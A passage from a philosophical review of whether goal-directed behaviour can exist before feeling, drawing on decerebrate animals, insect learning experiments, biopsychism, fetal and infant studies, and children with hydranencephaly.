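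To show that goal-directed behaviour came before feeling, researchers would need to date both in the same lineage, using a sign of feeling other than flexible behaviour itself. Evidence from one lineage would be enough, but the order could have differed in others, since vertebrates, insects and octopuses may have acquired feeling separately.

Proposed dates for the origin of consciousness range from the first living cells, about 3.8 billion years ago, to the first humans. Many researchers favour the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms roughly 540 to 520 million years ago. Fossils alone can't settle the date. De Weerd and Dung (2025) argue in *How to Live in the Moment* that an enlarged braincase or a stone tool is evidence of consciousness only if we already know something about what consciousness does, and we have to learn that from living humans and other animals.

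Comparisons between living species also tend to give only minimum ages. An ability that all vertebrates share probably goes back at least to their common ancestor, but it could be much older. If goal-directed behaviour and feeling both go back at least 520 million years, either might have come first. To establish that feeling came later, someone would have to show that an earlier goal-directed animal lacked it.

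### Learning without a brain

Mason and Lavery survey responses that they assume occur without feeling. These responses come from plants, protozoa, people who are unaware of a stimulus, spinal cords cut off from the brain, and "decerebrate" mammals and birds, which have lost the cerebrum and nearby structures such as the thalamus. Mason and Lavery argue that a fish could show every one of these responses without being sentient.

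Some of the responses look emotional. A decerebrate rat reacts to a harmful stimulus by crying out, licking the injured spot, trying to escape and attacking. But Clifford Woolf observed that the rat resumes grooming as soon as the stimulus stops. Morphine weakens the tail-withdrawal reflex even in rats with severed spinal cords, so the fact that a painkiller weakens a response doesn't show that the animal felt pain.

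Simple associative learning is also widespread. After experimenters paired a vibration with an electric shock, the single-celled *Paramecium* jerked backwards at the vibration alone. Decerebrate cats slowly learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and learned the new arrangement when the experimenters swapped the tones. One team reported that pea seedlings learned to grow towards a breeze that predicted light, but another team couldn't repeat the result.

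The experiments closest to agency involve learning from the consequences of an act. Rats with severed spinal cords learn to keep a hind leg raised if lowering it brings a shock, and they then learn to do the same with the other leg faster. In James Grau's experiments, a second group of spinal rats received the same shocks regardless of what their legs did and didn't learn. So the cord responds to the connection between the leg's position and the shock, not just to the shock.

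Decerebrate animals can do somewhat more. Rats facing down a slope normally turn to face uphill, but both intact and decerebrate rats learn to stop turning if it brings a shock to the tail. Decerebrate pigeons learned to direct their pecking at a key and to adjust it according to a light that signalled whether pecking would produce food.

In all these cases the animal already had the response, and learning changed only its form, timing or target. Mason and Lavery, following Grau, distinguish this from true operant learning, in which an animal acquires an arbitrary act outside its natural repertoire. They found little evidence of operant learning in any of their subjects. Decerebrate duck embryos learned to flex their feet to avoid shocks to their wings, but this may have been a modified reflex. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform to get out of a tank of water, whereas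 rats that had lost only the cortex and kept the thalamus succeeded.

The rats' failure in the water tank fits the idea that learning new ways to reach a goal depends on the same parts of the brain as feeling. But the operation also removes the hippocampus and much other brain tissue that a rat may need to learn where to climb.

These experiments do not show goal-directed action in the learning theorists' sense. A spinal cord could learn to keep a leg raised by storing a value for each position, without representing the shock. Nobody has shown that the cord would change its behaviour if the shock became harmless somewhere else. If the subjects felt nothing, the experiments show that simple learning from consequences does not require feeling. They leave open whether acting on a represented goal does.

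They also show this only if the subjects felt nothing, which Mason and Lavery openly assume. They assume that consciousness needs a nervous system, that the spinal cord of an animal with a brain cannot feel by itself, and that mammals and birds cannot feel without a cerebrum. They support the assumption about spinal cords by pointing out that damage outside the brain does not impair people's consciousness. That a person can be conscious without an intact cord doesn't quite show that a severed cord has no feelings of its own, though few people believe that it does. The assumption about the cerebrum is more doubtful, because if Panksepp was right that affects arise deep in the brainstem, the decerebrate rat's cries may express pain.

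Even with these assumptions, a rat's spinal cord is weak evidence about evolutionary history. Although it shows what a simple circuit can do, it evolved in animals with brains, so we can't infer from it what any early animal did. *Paramecium* is more relevant, because its ancestors separated from ours before there were any nervous systems. If it feels nothing, associative learning occurs without feeling in at least one lineage. However, pursuing a goal takes much more than learning that one event predicts another.

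### Abilities that might require feeling

The survey also suggests, by elimination, some possible signs of feeling. One is working memory, since people with blindsight can reach around an obstacle they say they can't see, but not if they have to wait two seconds first. Others are mirror self-recognition and memory for particular past events. Mason and Lavery note that these abilities mostly involve sights, smells and sounds. A fish that recognises itself in a mirror may see its body and feel it move without ever feeling pain.

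They therefore propose a mirror test in which the mark matters to the animal. A fish would repeatedly see two marks on its head in the mirror, such as a black triangle that hurts and a white circle that doesn't. Later, the experimenters would put a painless triangle or circle on its tail, where it could see the mark directly. If the fish reacted differently to the triangle, it would have connected an unpleasant state with a mark on its own body.

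Animals might also be able to report their states by pressing levers. Experimenters trained rats to press one lever when they had an alcohol hangover and another when they did not. The rats also chose the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily schedule, similar to jet lag. This suggests they were responding to how they felt rather than to a particular drug. But a decerebrate pigeon can use a light to decide whether to peck, so a rat might use an internal signal in the same way without feeling it. Mason and Lavery suggest requiring over 90% accuracy, which people who are unaware of a stimulus never seem to reach, and letting the animal decline to answer when wrong answers are penalised.

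Operant learning, especially the goal-directed kind, matters most to the question of which came first, because it may require feeling. Mason and Lavery suggest testing this by giving people a lever, a button and a switch with almost no instructions. One would deliver a reward too faint to notice, such as a tiny dose of a pleasant drug, another would deliver an unnoticeable punishment, and the third would do nothing. If people never came to prefer the rewarded control, this would support the idea that animals need to feel rewards to learn new actions for them. Many fish would then probably be sentient, since goldfish have learned to push a lever for food and Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for a chance to display to a rival.

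Mason and Lavery are harsh about everything that fails their test. They say that responses equally consistent with awareness and its absence have little or no value as evidence, however many of them an animal shows. In terms of probability,

odds of sentience afterwards = odds before × P(response | sentient) ÷ P(response | not sentient).

If a response is as likely without sentience as with it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and ten such responses are no better evidence of sentience than one. Finding a response in a severed spinal cord shows that it is possible without sentience, but not that it is equally likely. If the ratio were 1.5, ten independent responses would multiply the odds of sentience by about 58. But licking a wound, limping and avoiding the place where the injury happened are hardly independent, because one unfelt system for detecting damage could produce all three. Mason and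 Lavery are therefore right to distrust long lists of responses, but they go too far if they mean that such responses are no evidence at all.

### Open-ended learning as a sign of consciousness

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka propose a particular kind of learning as evidence that consciousness has arrived. They call it unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can form so many different associations that it could never form them all in its lifetime. According to Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, it has five features:

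- The animal can learn about patterns of several features, such as something black and yellow that buzzes and has a certain smell.
- It can learn about things that are new to it and that trigger no reflex.
- It can build chains, so that something it has learned to value can teach it to value something else.
- It can link events with a gap between them, as in trace conditioning.
- It can quickly change the value it gives to a stimulus or an action, for example after outcome devaluation.

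They argue that any animal capable of unlimited associative learning is conscious, because such learning needs eight capacities that are together enough for consciousness in a living thing: making information widely available in the brain, binding features into objects, attending selectively, representing the world and the body, integrating information over time, evaluating things, acting through a body, and distinguishing oneself from everything else. The conclusion follows whether or not any one of the eight is necessary for consciousness.

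Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates can learn in this way, as can octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. If so, consciousness probably arose at least three times, and had appeared in vertebrates by the Cambrian. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (2016), an earlier statement of the proposal, also places the emergence of sentience, broadly defined as any experience, in the Cambrian.

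This history is most naturally read as showing that simple goal-seeking came before feeling. Sea slugs and roundworms can learn associations and steer towards food, but Ginsburg and Jablonka suspect that they lack open-ended learning. Ancestors like these would have sought food and avoided danger for a long time with little or no conscious experience. Fully flexible agency would then have appeared with consciousness, because sensitivity to devaluation is one of the five features and acting through a body is one of the eight capacities.

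But the proposal doesn't strictly imply this order. Birch and colleagues emphasise that unlimited associative learning can show that an animal is conscious, but that an animal without it may still be conscious. If sea slugs feel pain, feeling came before fully flexible agency. Birch and colleagues also expect the five features to be correlated but allow exceptions, so some ancestor may have acquired goal-directed action before the others. That ancestor could have lacked feeling without contradicting the proposal.

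Walter Veit gives a reason to expect that flexible choice and feeling evolved at the same time. Cambrian animals could do many more things than their ancestors, so they faced harder choices, such as whether to feed or hide. Veit thinks felt pleasure and pain gave them a common scale for comparing their options. De Weerd and Dung reply that this explains why such animals needed valence, but not why the valence had to be felt. Veit allows that an unfelt scale could also have let them compare options, and argues only that a felt one was more efficient. As de Weerd and Dung point out, he gives no evidence that it was.

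Birch and colleagues predict that people can form at most simple associations with a stimulus they are unaware of. Trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the cue from the outcome, should therefore be impossible without awareness. However, Mason and Lavery list reports of trace conditioning with subliminal cues, in sleeping people, and in decerebrate guinea pigs. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex also learned that a cue in the blind part of their vision predicted juice a moment later. Trace conditioning in general is therefore a poor sign of consciousness, though learning exactly how long the gap lasts may still require awareness.

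Experiments on people may not be able to refute the proposal. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, quotes an objection from Heather Browning and Walter Veit that even if people could do all of this learning unconsciously, they would be doing it with brains capable of consciousness. It could still be true that only conscious animals have the brain structures this learning requires.

### Consciousness as a help to learning

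Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who has collaborated with Ginsburg and Jablonka, has also proposed a less ambitious link between experience and learning. In *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, his 2020 review of their book, he calls learning an obvious candidate for something that experience might "facilitate or enable", while noting how much people seem to learn from stimuli they don't consciously perceive. In a separate paper on invertebrates, he suggested that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier, including trace conditioning, rapidly reversing what one has learned, and learning across different senses.

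Birch calls this approach "theory-light" because it assumes only that consciousness helps cognition in some way, without requiring a full theory of how. Researchers would first identify which abilities improve together when people become aware of a stimulus. They would then look for the same cluster of abilities in an animal, and test whether masking a stimulus removes the whole cluster while leaving simpler learning intact.

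If experience facilitates these abilities without being required for them, goal-directed behaviour could easily have come first. An unfeeling ancestor might have reversed its choices slowly and connected sights with smells poorly, and its descendants might have done both better once they had experiences. Someone who thinks these abilities require experience has to reject that history. Birch's hypothesis doesn't settle which view is right. It also concerns conscious perception in general, so if a bee passed the test with a masked colour, that would be evidence that it sees consciously, but not that anything feels good or bad to it.

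### Bees, ants, flies and crickets

Arthropods are a useful test because some behave flexibly, yet their brains are so unlike ours that their sentience remains in serious doubt. Delon and colleagues admit that we need much more evidence about how arthropods evaluate the possible results of their actions.

Some of the best evidence concerns how insects weigh harm against reward. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and colleagues let bumblebees choose between coloured feeders, some of which were heated to 55 °C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones offered equally strong sugar solution, but used them more as the solution in the cool ones became weaker. They relied on remembered colours, so the choice probably depended on the brain and not only on nerves in the feet. The bees must have had some way of comparing heat with sugar. Veit disagrees with de Weerd and Dung about whether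 such a comparison involves pain and pleasure.

Ants also judge food against what they expect. Stephanie Wendt, Tomer Czaczkes and colleagues reported in 2019 that ants accustomed to a strong sugar solution were less willing to accept a moderate one than ants accustomed to the moderate one, while ants accustomed to a weak solution were more willing. This suggests that ants remember how good earlier food was and don't just respond to how sweet the current food is.

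Bumblebees can also learn arbitrary actions. In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues showed that bees could learn to move a small ball to a target for a sugar reward, partly by watching another bee do it. The trained bee had always moved the farthest of three balls, but the bees that had watched it usually moved the nearest. This behaviour is unlikely to be a modified reflex, and Mason and Lavery found no convincing evidence of this kind of operant learning in any of their unfeeling subjects.

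Tests of devaluation in insects have mostly used Pavlovian responses. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (2021) reports that crickets deprived of water for three days learned in four trials that an odour predicted water. After drinking as much as they wanted the next day, they no longer preferred that odour to another, although control tests showed that they could still smell and explore normally. After extended training, however, drinking freely no longer changed their response, much as overtrained rats may go on pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Honeybees also responded less to an odour that predicted sugar after experimenters had paired the sugar with bitter quinine.

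Michael Krashes, Scott Waddell and colleagues found a comparable result in fruit flies in 2009. Flies that had learned to associate an odour with sugar later approached the odour when hungry, but much less when they had eaten.

The cricket experiment suggests that an insect can represent an outcome and its current value. Goal-directed action also requires representing the link between the insect's own act and the outcome, which the experiment did not test because the water did not depend on anything the crickets did. The result does not show whether feeling had a role either. The crickets had drunk until they wanted no more, so they could have learned the water's lower value from how it felt to drink it.

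In a better test, experimenters would teach bumblebees two actions, perhaps moving a ball for one flavour of sugar solution and pulling a string for another, and then devalue one flavour, as is done with rats.

Studies of emotion in insects, like studies of their choices, have difficulty showing that the insects feel anything. In 2025, Fei Peng and colleagues reported that bumblebees were quicker to approach an ambiguous colour after contact with another bee that had just drunk sugar solution. A good mood could have spread between the bees, but so could an unfelt state that made them expect rewards more.

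Bees are therefore plausible candidates for both goal-directed action and feeling, so they are less helpful for working out which came first. Fossils don't show which came first either. Some Cambrian arthropods had brains much like those of modern arthropods in size and structure. If modern arthropods feel, this suggests that arthropods have felt for more than 500 million years. By the same reasoning, if modern arthropods pursue goals, arthropods have probably done so for just as long.

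### The view that everything alive feels

Some biologists and philosophers think that every living thing, past or present, can feel. Ernst Haeckel named this view "biopsychism" in 1892. If it is true, the bacteria that swam towards food billions of years ago already felt something, and goal-directed behaviour could not have come before sentience.

Thompson considers how the view might follow from the account of life that Barandiaran and colleagues use to define agency. The argument goes roughly like this:

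1. A living thing continually produces itself and will fall apart if it stops.
2. It regulates its activity to stay alive, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad.
3. Responding to conditions as good or bad involves attraction and repulsion, which have positive and negative valence.
4. So every living thing is sentient.

Thompson thinks the problem with the argument is its third premise. Swimming towards food is good for a bacterium, but we can explain it without supposing that anything feels good. The argument also proves too much, because an immune system or an ant colony seems to maintain and regulate itself in a similar way, and we don't usually think of either as a single creature with feelings.

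Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue instead that behaviour without sentience would be fixed and reflex-like, and that the earliest cells needed more flexibility to survive in changing surroundings. But they need to explain why flexibility requires feeling. They note that anaesthetics that make people unconscious also stop single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium* from responding. Critics reply that anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so the loss of a response doesn't show that the organism could feel.

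If every cell feels, it is also unclear what happens to those feelings in a body of trillions of cells. Reber and Baluška think each cell keeps its own sentience and contributes to the animal's. On their view, even a severed spinal cord consists of sentient cells, which is very different from what Mason and Lavery assume.

The opposing arguments aren't decisive either. Ginsburg and Jablonka note that people and animals can evaluate stimuli and coordinate movements unconsciously, and infer that bacteria could too. Thompson objects that unconscious processes such as adjusting posture occur in creatures whose whole way of living is conscious, so they tell us little about a bacterium, whose sensing and moving aren't part of a larger conscious life. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects biopsychism because, when he considers what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture".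 Thompson, who once watched the biologist Lynn Margulis's films of microbes while she argued that they were sentient, has no difficulty seeing feeling in what bacteria do.

He concludes that the evidence gives us no more reason to restrict sentience to animals than to extend it to all life. This seems too even-handed. People can say what they feel, and other mammals have many of the brain structures that we know matter for feeling in people. Bacteria have no comparable similarity to us. This doesn't prove that they feel nothing, but it gives us less reason to believe that they feel anything.

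If biopsychism is true, feeling has been present since life began, along with metabolism and cell membranes, but it doesn't follow that feeling is necessary for goal-directed action.

### When flexible behaviour is the evidence for feeling

If a researcher treats goal-directed learning as the sign of sentience, every animal that passes a devaluation test counts as sentient. The researcher will then never find a goal-directed animal that feels nothing, so goal-directed learning and sentience will seem to have arrived together in every lineage.

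Assuming the opposite causes the same problem. Someone who is sure that insects feel nothing will take each clever thing a bee does as further proof that agency doesn't need sentience. Thompson describes a more general form of the problem, which he credits to Eric Schwitzgebel. We need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which creatures are sentient, but we can't test such a theory without assuming something about which creatures are sentient.

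Ginsburg and Jablonka hope to avoid this by relying on capacities that most researchers already accept as sufficient for consciousness. But Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers object that researchers agree only that these capacities accompany consciousness in people, not that having them amounts to being conscious. Those who think a state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as having it would also say the list leaves out something essential. And even if the eight capacities are enough for some kind of experience, they may not be enough for anything to feel good or bad.

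De Weerd and Dung explain that if a researcher uses a theory to conclude that consciousness arose in the Cambrian, it is viciously circular to then treat that date as support for the theory, unless there is separate evidence for the date. Similarly, someone who identifies sentience by goal-directed behaviour can't use the matching dates of the two as evidence that one requires the other.

People are the best source of separate evidence because they can report whether they experienced something. If people can learn new goal-directed actions only for rewards they feel, then finding such learning in a fish is some evidence that the fish feels, and this evidence doesn't start from a guess about fish. But it still requires generalizing from people who briefly lack awareness to animals that may never have it. It also assumes that feeling plays the same role in learning in both, though fish might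 learn by some other means.

Birch's proposal to look for a pattern instead of a single skill would help. A robot bee might have every ability in the cluster without losing them together when a stimulus is masked. If real bees lost the same abilities as people under the same conditions and kept the same simpler ones, they would resemble us in a way that flexible behaviour alone does not guarantee. But masking might produce the pattern just by weakening the signal, so the experiments would need the same controls as those on people.

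An animal that passed the devaluation and contingency tests but showed no sign of this pattern would be the best candidate for a living relative of an unfeeling goal-seeker. Researchers still couldn't be certain that it felt nothing, because it might have feelings that don't contribute to the abilities in the cluster. Even if it felt nothing, its ancestors might have had feelings and lost them, as the ancestors of cave fish lost their eyes.

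## Whether goal-directed behaviour comes before feeling in a child's development

Researchers can follow children from the womb onwards, whereas they can't observe the ancestors of today's animals. Each child starts as a single cell, which presumably feels nothing, and grows into someone who feels and pursues goals. If children pursue goals before they feel anything, they are a real case of agency without experience.

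### Movements before birth

Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, put the first spontaneous movements at about 7.5 weeks of gestation, counted from the mother's last period (full term is about 40 weeks). How these movements become goal-directed is still unclear.

According to *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior*, fetuses often touch their faces from 10 to 12 weeks. They mostly touch parts of the body with many nerve endings, such as the mouth and the soles of the feet, and rarely the chest or abdomen. Perhaps they repeat movements that produce strong sensations. But a fetus's hands are close to its face much of the time, so some of this contact may be accidental.

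The way fetuses move their hands is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour. For *Wired to Be Social*, researchers used ultrasound to film five pairs of twins for 20 minutes at 14 weeks of pregnancy and again at 18. Movements towards the other twin lasted longer and slowed down more gradually than movements towards the wall of the womb. Stefania Zoia and colleagues found that by 22 weeks, single fetuses also moved their hands differently depending on which part of the face they were about to touch.

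Later in gestation, fetuses begin to open their mouths before the hand arrives. Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, reports that the proportion of touches anticipated in this way rose by about 8% each week between 24 and 36 weeks. She thinks this suggests purposeful action, though she admits that the basic difficulty in this research is telling an intentional movement from a reflex.

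These studies suggest that the fetal nervous system predicts where the hand will land and adjusts the movement accordingly. D.F.'s nervous system did the same when she posted a card through a slot whose angle she couldn't report, but she had also decided to post the card. The fetal studies don't show that a fetus chooses to touch its mouth because it values the result.

### Sucking for a voice and kicking for a mobile

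Newborns can learn what their actions bring about. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten babies less than three days old a nipple connected to recording equipment. The length of the pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether the baby heard its mother or another woman reading the same story. Longer pauses produced the mother's voice for half the babies, and shorter pauses did for the other half. Eight of the ten changed their pauses in the direction that produced their mother's voice.

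The study was very small, but later experiments have repeatedly found the same preference. Newborns also prefer a recording of their mother's voice altered to sound as it would in the womb, so they probably learned the voice before birth.

A baby, like the rat in the maze, could do this by storing a value for each length of pause, so the behaviour isn't yet evidence of goal-directed action. The experiment also can't show whether the voice felt pleasant or only rewarded the baby without any feeling.

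By two or three months, babies can learn to kick more when a kick moves a mobile hanging above them. *Infant Exploratory Learning* describes four-month-olds learning a less natural movement, in which the hip and knee no longer bend and straighten together. Babies who watched a mobile they couldn't control didn't kick more, so excitement at seeing it move doesn't explain the extra kicking.

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, used motion tracking to find when babies about three months old discovered that they controlled the mobile. A baby's rate of movement could jump abruptly, which the researchers interpret as the moment of discovery. Babies made this discovery in different ways. Pauses also mattered, because a baby who stops kicking and sees the mobile stop learns what happens without the action as well as with it.

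*Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment* (2024) applied machine learning to the movements of three-month-olds in the same task. The "awareness" in the title refers to awareness that one's movements affect the mobile, and the evidence for it is the movements themselves. A rat's spinal cord can also learn from consequences to keep a leg raised after being cut off from the brain, so the kicking alone doesn't show that a baby feels anything. However, babies learn something more arbitrary than keeping a leg raised, and they apparently do it to see a toy move.

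### The first successes with outcome devaluation

The stricter test of goal-directed behaviour is whether children stop an action when they no longer value its outcome. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* concludes that babies can predict the effects of their actions after about nine months, but prediction alone isn't enough to pass this test.

In 2008, Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson taught children to touch two icons on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. They then showed the children one of the cartoons repeatedly until it lost its appeal. When the icons returned but no longer played anything, children aged two to four mostly touched the icon for the other cartoon. Children younger than about two showed no such preference.

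Ben Kenward and colleagues found a similar age difference in 2009 by making an outcome more valuable. Children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box, and the experimenters then made the object more desirable for some of them. When the object later disappeared, these children were more likely than the others to press the button if they were 24 months old, but not if they were 14 or 19 months old.

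Toddlers may fail the test for reasons unrelated to goals. One who never tires of a cartoon, for example, has no reason to avoid its icon. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when an experiment doesn't lower an outcome's value enough, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, found that even three- and four-year-olds took the cartoons' value into account only if they had learned both actions together rather than in separate sessions. Children have clearly passed at two, but the ability could therefore develop earlier.

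### When experience begins

Researchers agree much less about when experience begins. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists views ranging from before 24 weeks of gestation to more than six months after birth. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked 247 people at two conferences which view they favoured. The largest group, 44%, chose the period from about 24 weeks of gestation until birth. Another 13% chose an earlier point in pregnancy, 10% birth, 13% the first six months of life and 6% a later time. The rest were undecided.

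The respondents chose to take part, and most people at the conferences didn't answer, so the survey is only a rough guide even to expert opinion. It does show that few people at these meetings think babies become conscious only late in their first year or after it. Asked what newborns experience, 87% said they have affective experiences, but only 35% said they have "agentive" ones. Respondents who didn't attribute agentive experiences to newborns may still think newborns can act, because the question was about experiences, presumably including the experience of acting.

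The usual reason for choosing 24 weeks is that the connections carrying signals from the senses through the thalamus to the cortex form at around that age. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development*, a 2022 review, concludes that consciousness is unlikely before then, though it found only eight relevant papers. The connections may also be necessary for experience but not sufficient for it.

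In *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), Bayne and colleagues discuss whether experience starts around birth or needs abilities that children lack until at least their first birthday. In *Markers of consciousness in infants*, Frohlich and Bayne (2024) look for an age around which several signs of consciousness that researchers have tested in adults first appear. They conclude that babies are probably conscious by five months, if not earlier.

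One of their signs comes from an experiment in which a baby hears the same short sequence of tones over and over, always ending in an odd note. The odd note becomes expected, so a sequence that ends without it breaks the overall pattern, even though all its notes are the same. Adults generally show a late brain response to this kind of surprise only when they are conscious. Newborns show a similar response, and so do fetuses of 35 weeks and older. But the fetuses didn't respond to the odd note within a sequence, so they may have heard each sequence as a single sound and noticed only that the sound had changed.

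Two other signs appear later. When two pictures follow each other quickly, attention to the first can stop people from noticing the second. Five-month-olds show this effect, but it lasts about 1,200 milliseconds, compared with 200 in adults. At the same age, babies consistently combine a spoken "ba" with lips forming "ga" and hear "da", which adults do only if they consciously see the lips.

These are all signs of conscious perception, not of pleasure or pain. Frohlich and Bayne leave pain out because researchers have no well-confirmed way to distinguish felt pain from the mere detection of harm in young infants. As recently as the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on babies without anaesthesia, partly because many doctors thought newborns had only reflexes. In 2015, Sezgi Goksan and colleagues found that a mild poke to the foot activated 20 brain regions in adults and 18 of those in newborns.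 This makes it more likely that newborns feel pain, but the two regions not activated in newborns were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which are both involved in evaluation.

In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) say that, like Panksepp, they think feeling originates in the upper brainstem. One system there keeps the brain awake, and another, the periaqueductal gray, makes states pleasant or unpleasant. Both mature well before the cortex. Sal-Sarria and colleagues consider the evidence for experience weak at 15 weeks of pregnancy and still insufficient for a strong claim at 23 to 28 weeks. They take the anatomy, together with fetal behaviour in the last third of pregnancy, as evidence of primitive feeling. In that period, fetuses have organised cycles of sleep and waking, take an interest in new events and withdraw from unpleasant ones.

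But sleep cycles, withdrawal and the facial expressions that Reissland describes could all occur without feeling. At 32 weeks, fetuses whose mothers had swallowed capsules of kale powder made more cry-like faces than those exposed to carrot. By 36 weeks they made fewer, and Reissland takes the change as evidence against a reflex, but simple reflexes can also weaken with repetition.

Researchers also dispute whether a fetus is ever awake. Based on research on animals, David Mellor and colleagues proposed that natural sedatives in the womb prevent it from waking before birth. *The fetal pain paradox* replies that these substances sedate a human fetus only at artificially high doses, and that fetuses can be roused. Hugo Lagercrantz suggests that a surge of noradrenaline wakes the brain at birth. Sal-Sarria and colleagues accept that the surge is important but think experience begins before it.

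The estimates that put the start of experience latest come from theories about what makes a state conscious. On one theory, conscious sight requires signals to travel back from later to earlier stages of visual processing. In adults, a mask disrupts those signals and hides the image. Babies under about seven months can see images that a mask would hide from older babies, which may mean they don't yet have these return signals. This is strange evidence that young babies lack experience, since they detect an image that older babies miss.

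Higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's, on which consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states, tend to imply that consciousness starts later still. If those thoughts require the concept of a mental state, children might not be conscious until they are three or four. Many people would see the implication that two-year-olds are unconscious as a reason to reject the theory, but supporters can avoid it by allowing simpler kinds of self-monitoring.

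### Children born without most of the cortex

Studying children with hydranencephaly can help test whether feeling depends on the cortex. In these children, fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres, usually before birth, while the brainstem remains. *Unveiling what is absent within* gives a rate of less than one in 10,000 births and reports that most of the children die within weeks or months, although more now live past the age of five.

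Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children and judged all four to be conscious. The neuroscientist Björn Merker reached the same conclusion in 2007. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of how he studied the children. He joined an internet group for their carers, read more than 26,000 of its messages and saved about 1,200. He also spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old.

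In Merker's account, the children smile and laugh when pleased, and cry or arch their backs when upset. They recognise familiar people and prefer particular toys and tunes. Some kick objects hanging in a frame to make a noise, or press a switch to turn on a favourite toy, and look excited when it works. Three-month-olds do much the same with a mobile.

The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Parents who care for a very sick child have strong reasons to see feeling in what the child does. Merker selected about one message in 20 for being informative or revealing, and children well enough to go to Disney World are probably not typical. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* notes that part of the cortex sometimes survives at the back of the brain and that the thalamus is usually intact. The decerebrate rats in Mason and Lavery's review had lost the thalamus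 as well as the cortex, so the children could feel even if the rats didn't.

Laughing at a favourite tune after hearing it many times is better evidence of feeling than pulling away from a pinprick, because it involves recognition and preference. If the children feel, the slow growth of the cortex is a poor reason to deny feeling to newborns; otherwise, they are an example of learned action without feeling. Nobody seems to have tested them for outcome devaluation, though a child who can use two switches to play two tunes could in principle take the test.

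### Comparing the timelines

Which comes first depends on what we count as agency and when experience begins. In the table, "behaviour" means the kind named at the top of the column.

| If experience begins | Adjusting a movement to its target (by about 22 weeks of gestation) | Learning what an action brings (birth to 3 months) | Passing a devaluation test (about 2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the last third of pregnancy | Behaviour first | Experience first | Experience first |
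| At birth | Behaviour first | At about the same time | Experience first |
| At 6 or 7 months | Behaviour first | Behaviour first | Experience first |
| At 3 or 4 years | Behaviour first | Behaviour first | Behaviour first |

By the weakest standard, goal-directed behaviour comes before feeling unless feeling begins earlier in pregnancy than is usually thought. This does little to challenge people who think agency requires sentience, since they can deny that the fetus is pursuing a goal, just as they can with bacteria.

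If goal-directed behaviour is judged by the devaluation test, experience comes before it on every view except the most demanding. Feeling probably does too, since it is hard to believe that a one-year-old crying over a bumped head feels nothing. Better tests might show that younger children can pass, but the children would have to be much younger to change the order for anyone who thinks newborns feel.

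The choice of theory matters most in the middle column. Someone who places feeling in the brainstem will say that a newborn feels pleasure at its mother's voice and learns to suck in order to hear it. Someone who thinks consciousness needs return signals in the visual cortex may say that the baby learns to kick to move a mobile it doesn't consciously see. The second person would still have to show that the baby has no other experiences, including feelings.

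Some researchers' methods also rule out certain orders of development in advance. Scientific American describes a strict camp that considers a being conscious only once it shows abilities such as decision-making and self-reflection. By that standard, no child could feel before it could make decisions. Frohlich and Bayne treat intentional agency as a reliable sign of consciousness, though babies' poor control of their bodies makes it hard to use. As with animals, such a sign can't show whether agency or consciousness came first.

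### What the order can show

Even if feeling comes before goal-directed action in a child's development, that doesn't show that feeling is necessary for it. Most babies get their first teeth before they walk, but nobody needs teeth to walk. Feeling and goal-directed action might depend on parts of the brain that mature at different speeds. Sal-Sarria and colleagues point out that the frontal cortex goes on developing for decades, while the brainstem is largely complete at birth. A toddler might fail a devaluation test because they can't reliably remember which icon played which cartoon, however strongly they felt about the cartoons.

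Feeling might also help children learn to pursue goals, even if they can learn in other ways. The children in the 2008 experiment had watched one cartoon until they were tired of it, so they may have learned to value it less because it felt boring. That would fit Dickinson and Balleine's hypothesis, but a change in stored values without any feeling could explain the same choices, as it could in rats.

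Finding that goal-directed behaviour comes before feeling would show more than finding the reverse, but only about the kind of behaviour that came first. If a fetus adjusts its hand movements without feeling, those movements don't require feeling, but choosing between cartoons still might. The fetus's brain also developed from genes inherited from ancestors that felt, so its behaviour wouldn't show that such a brain could have evolved without feeling.

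Premature babies could help to separate some of the causes. A baby born eight weeks early has had eight more weeks of experience outside the womb than a full-term baby of the same age since conception. If premature babies discovered their control of the mobile sooner after conception than full-term babies, the maturing brain couldn't be the whole explanation. But they would have had more practice as well as more feelings. To separate practice from feeling, researchers would have to change how an outcome felt without changing what the baby could learn from it, and the baby couldn't tell them whether they had succeeded.

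## Whether a being that pursues goals and feels nothing is possible, and whether it can be harmed

Nobody has found a clear case of an agent that feels nothing. The people in the experiments on hidden cues were all conscious, and researchers disagree about whether ants, fetuses and newborns feel. Philosophers have therefore turned mainly to zombies, corporations and machines, where it is easier to accept, or to stipulate, that there is no feeling.

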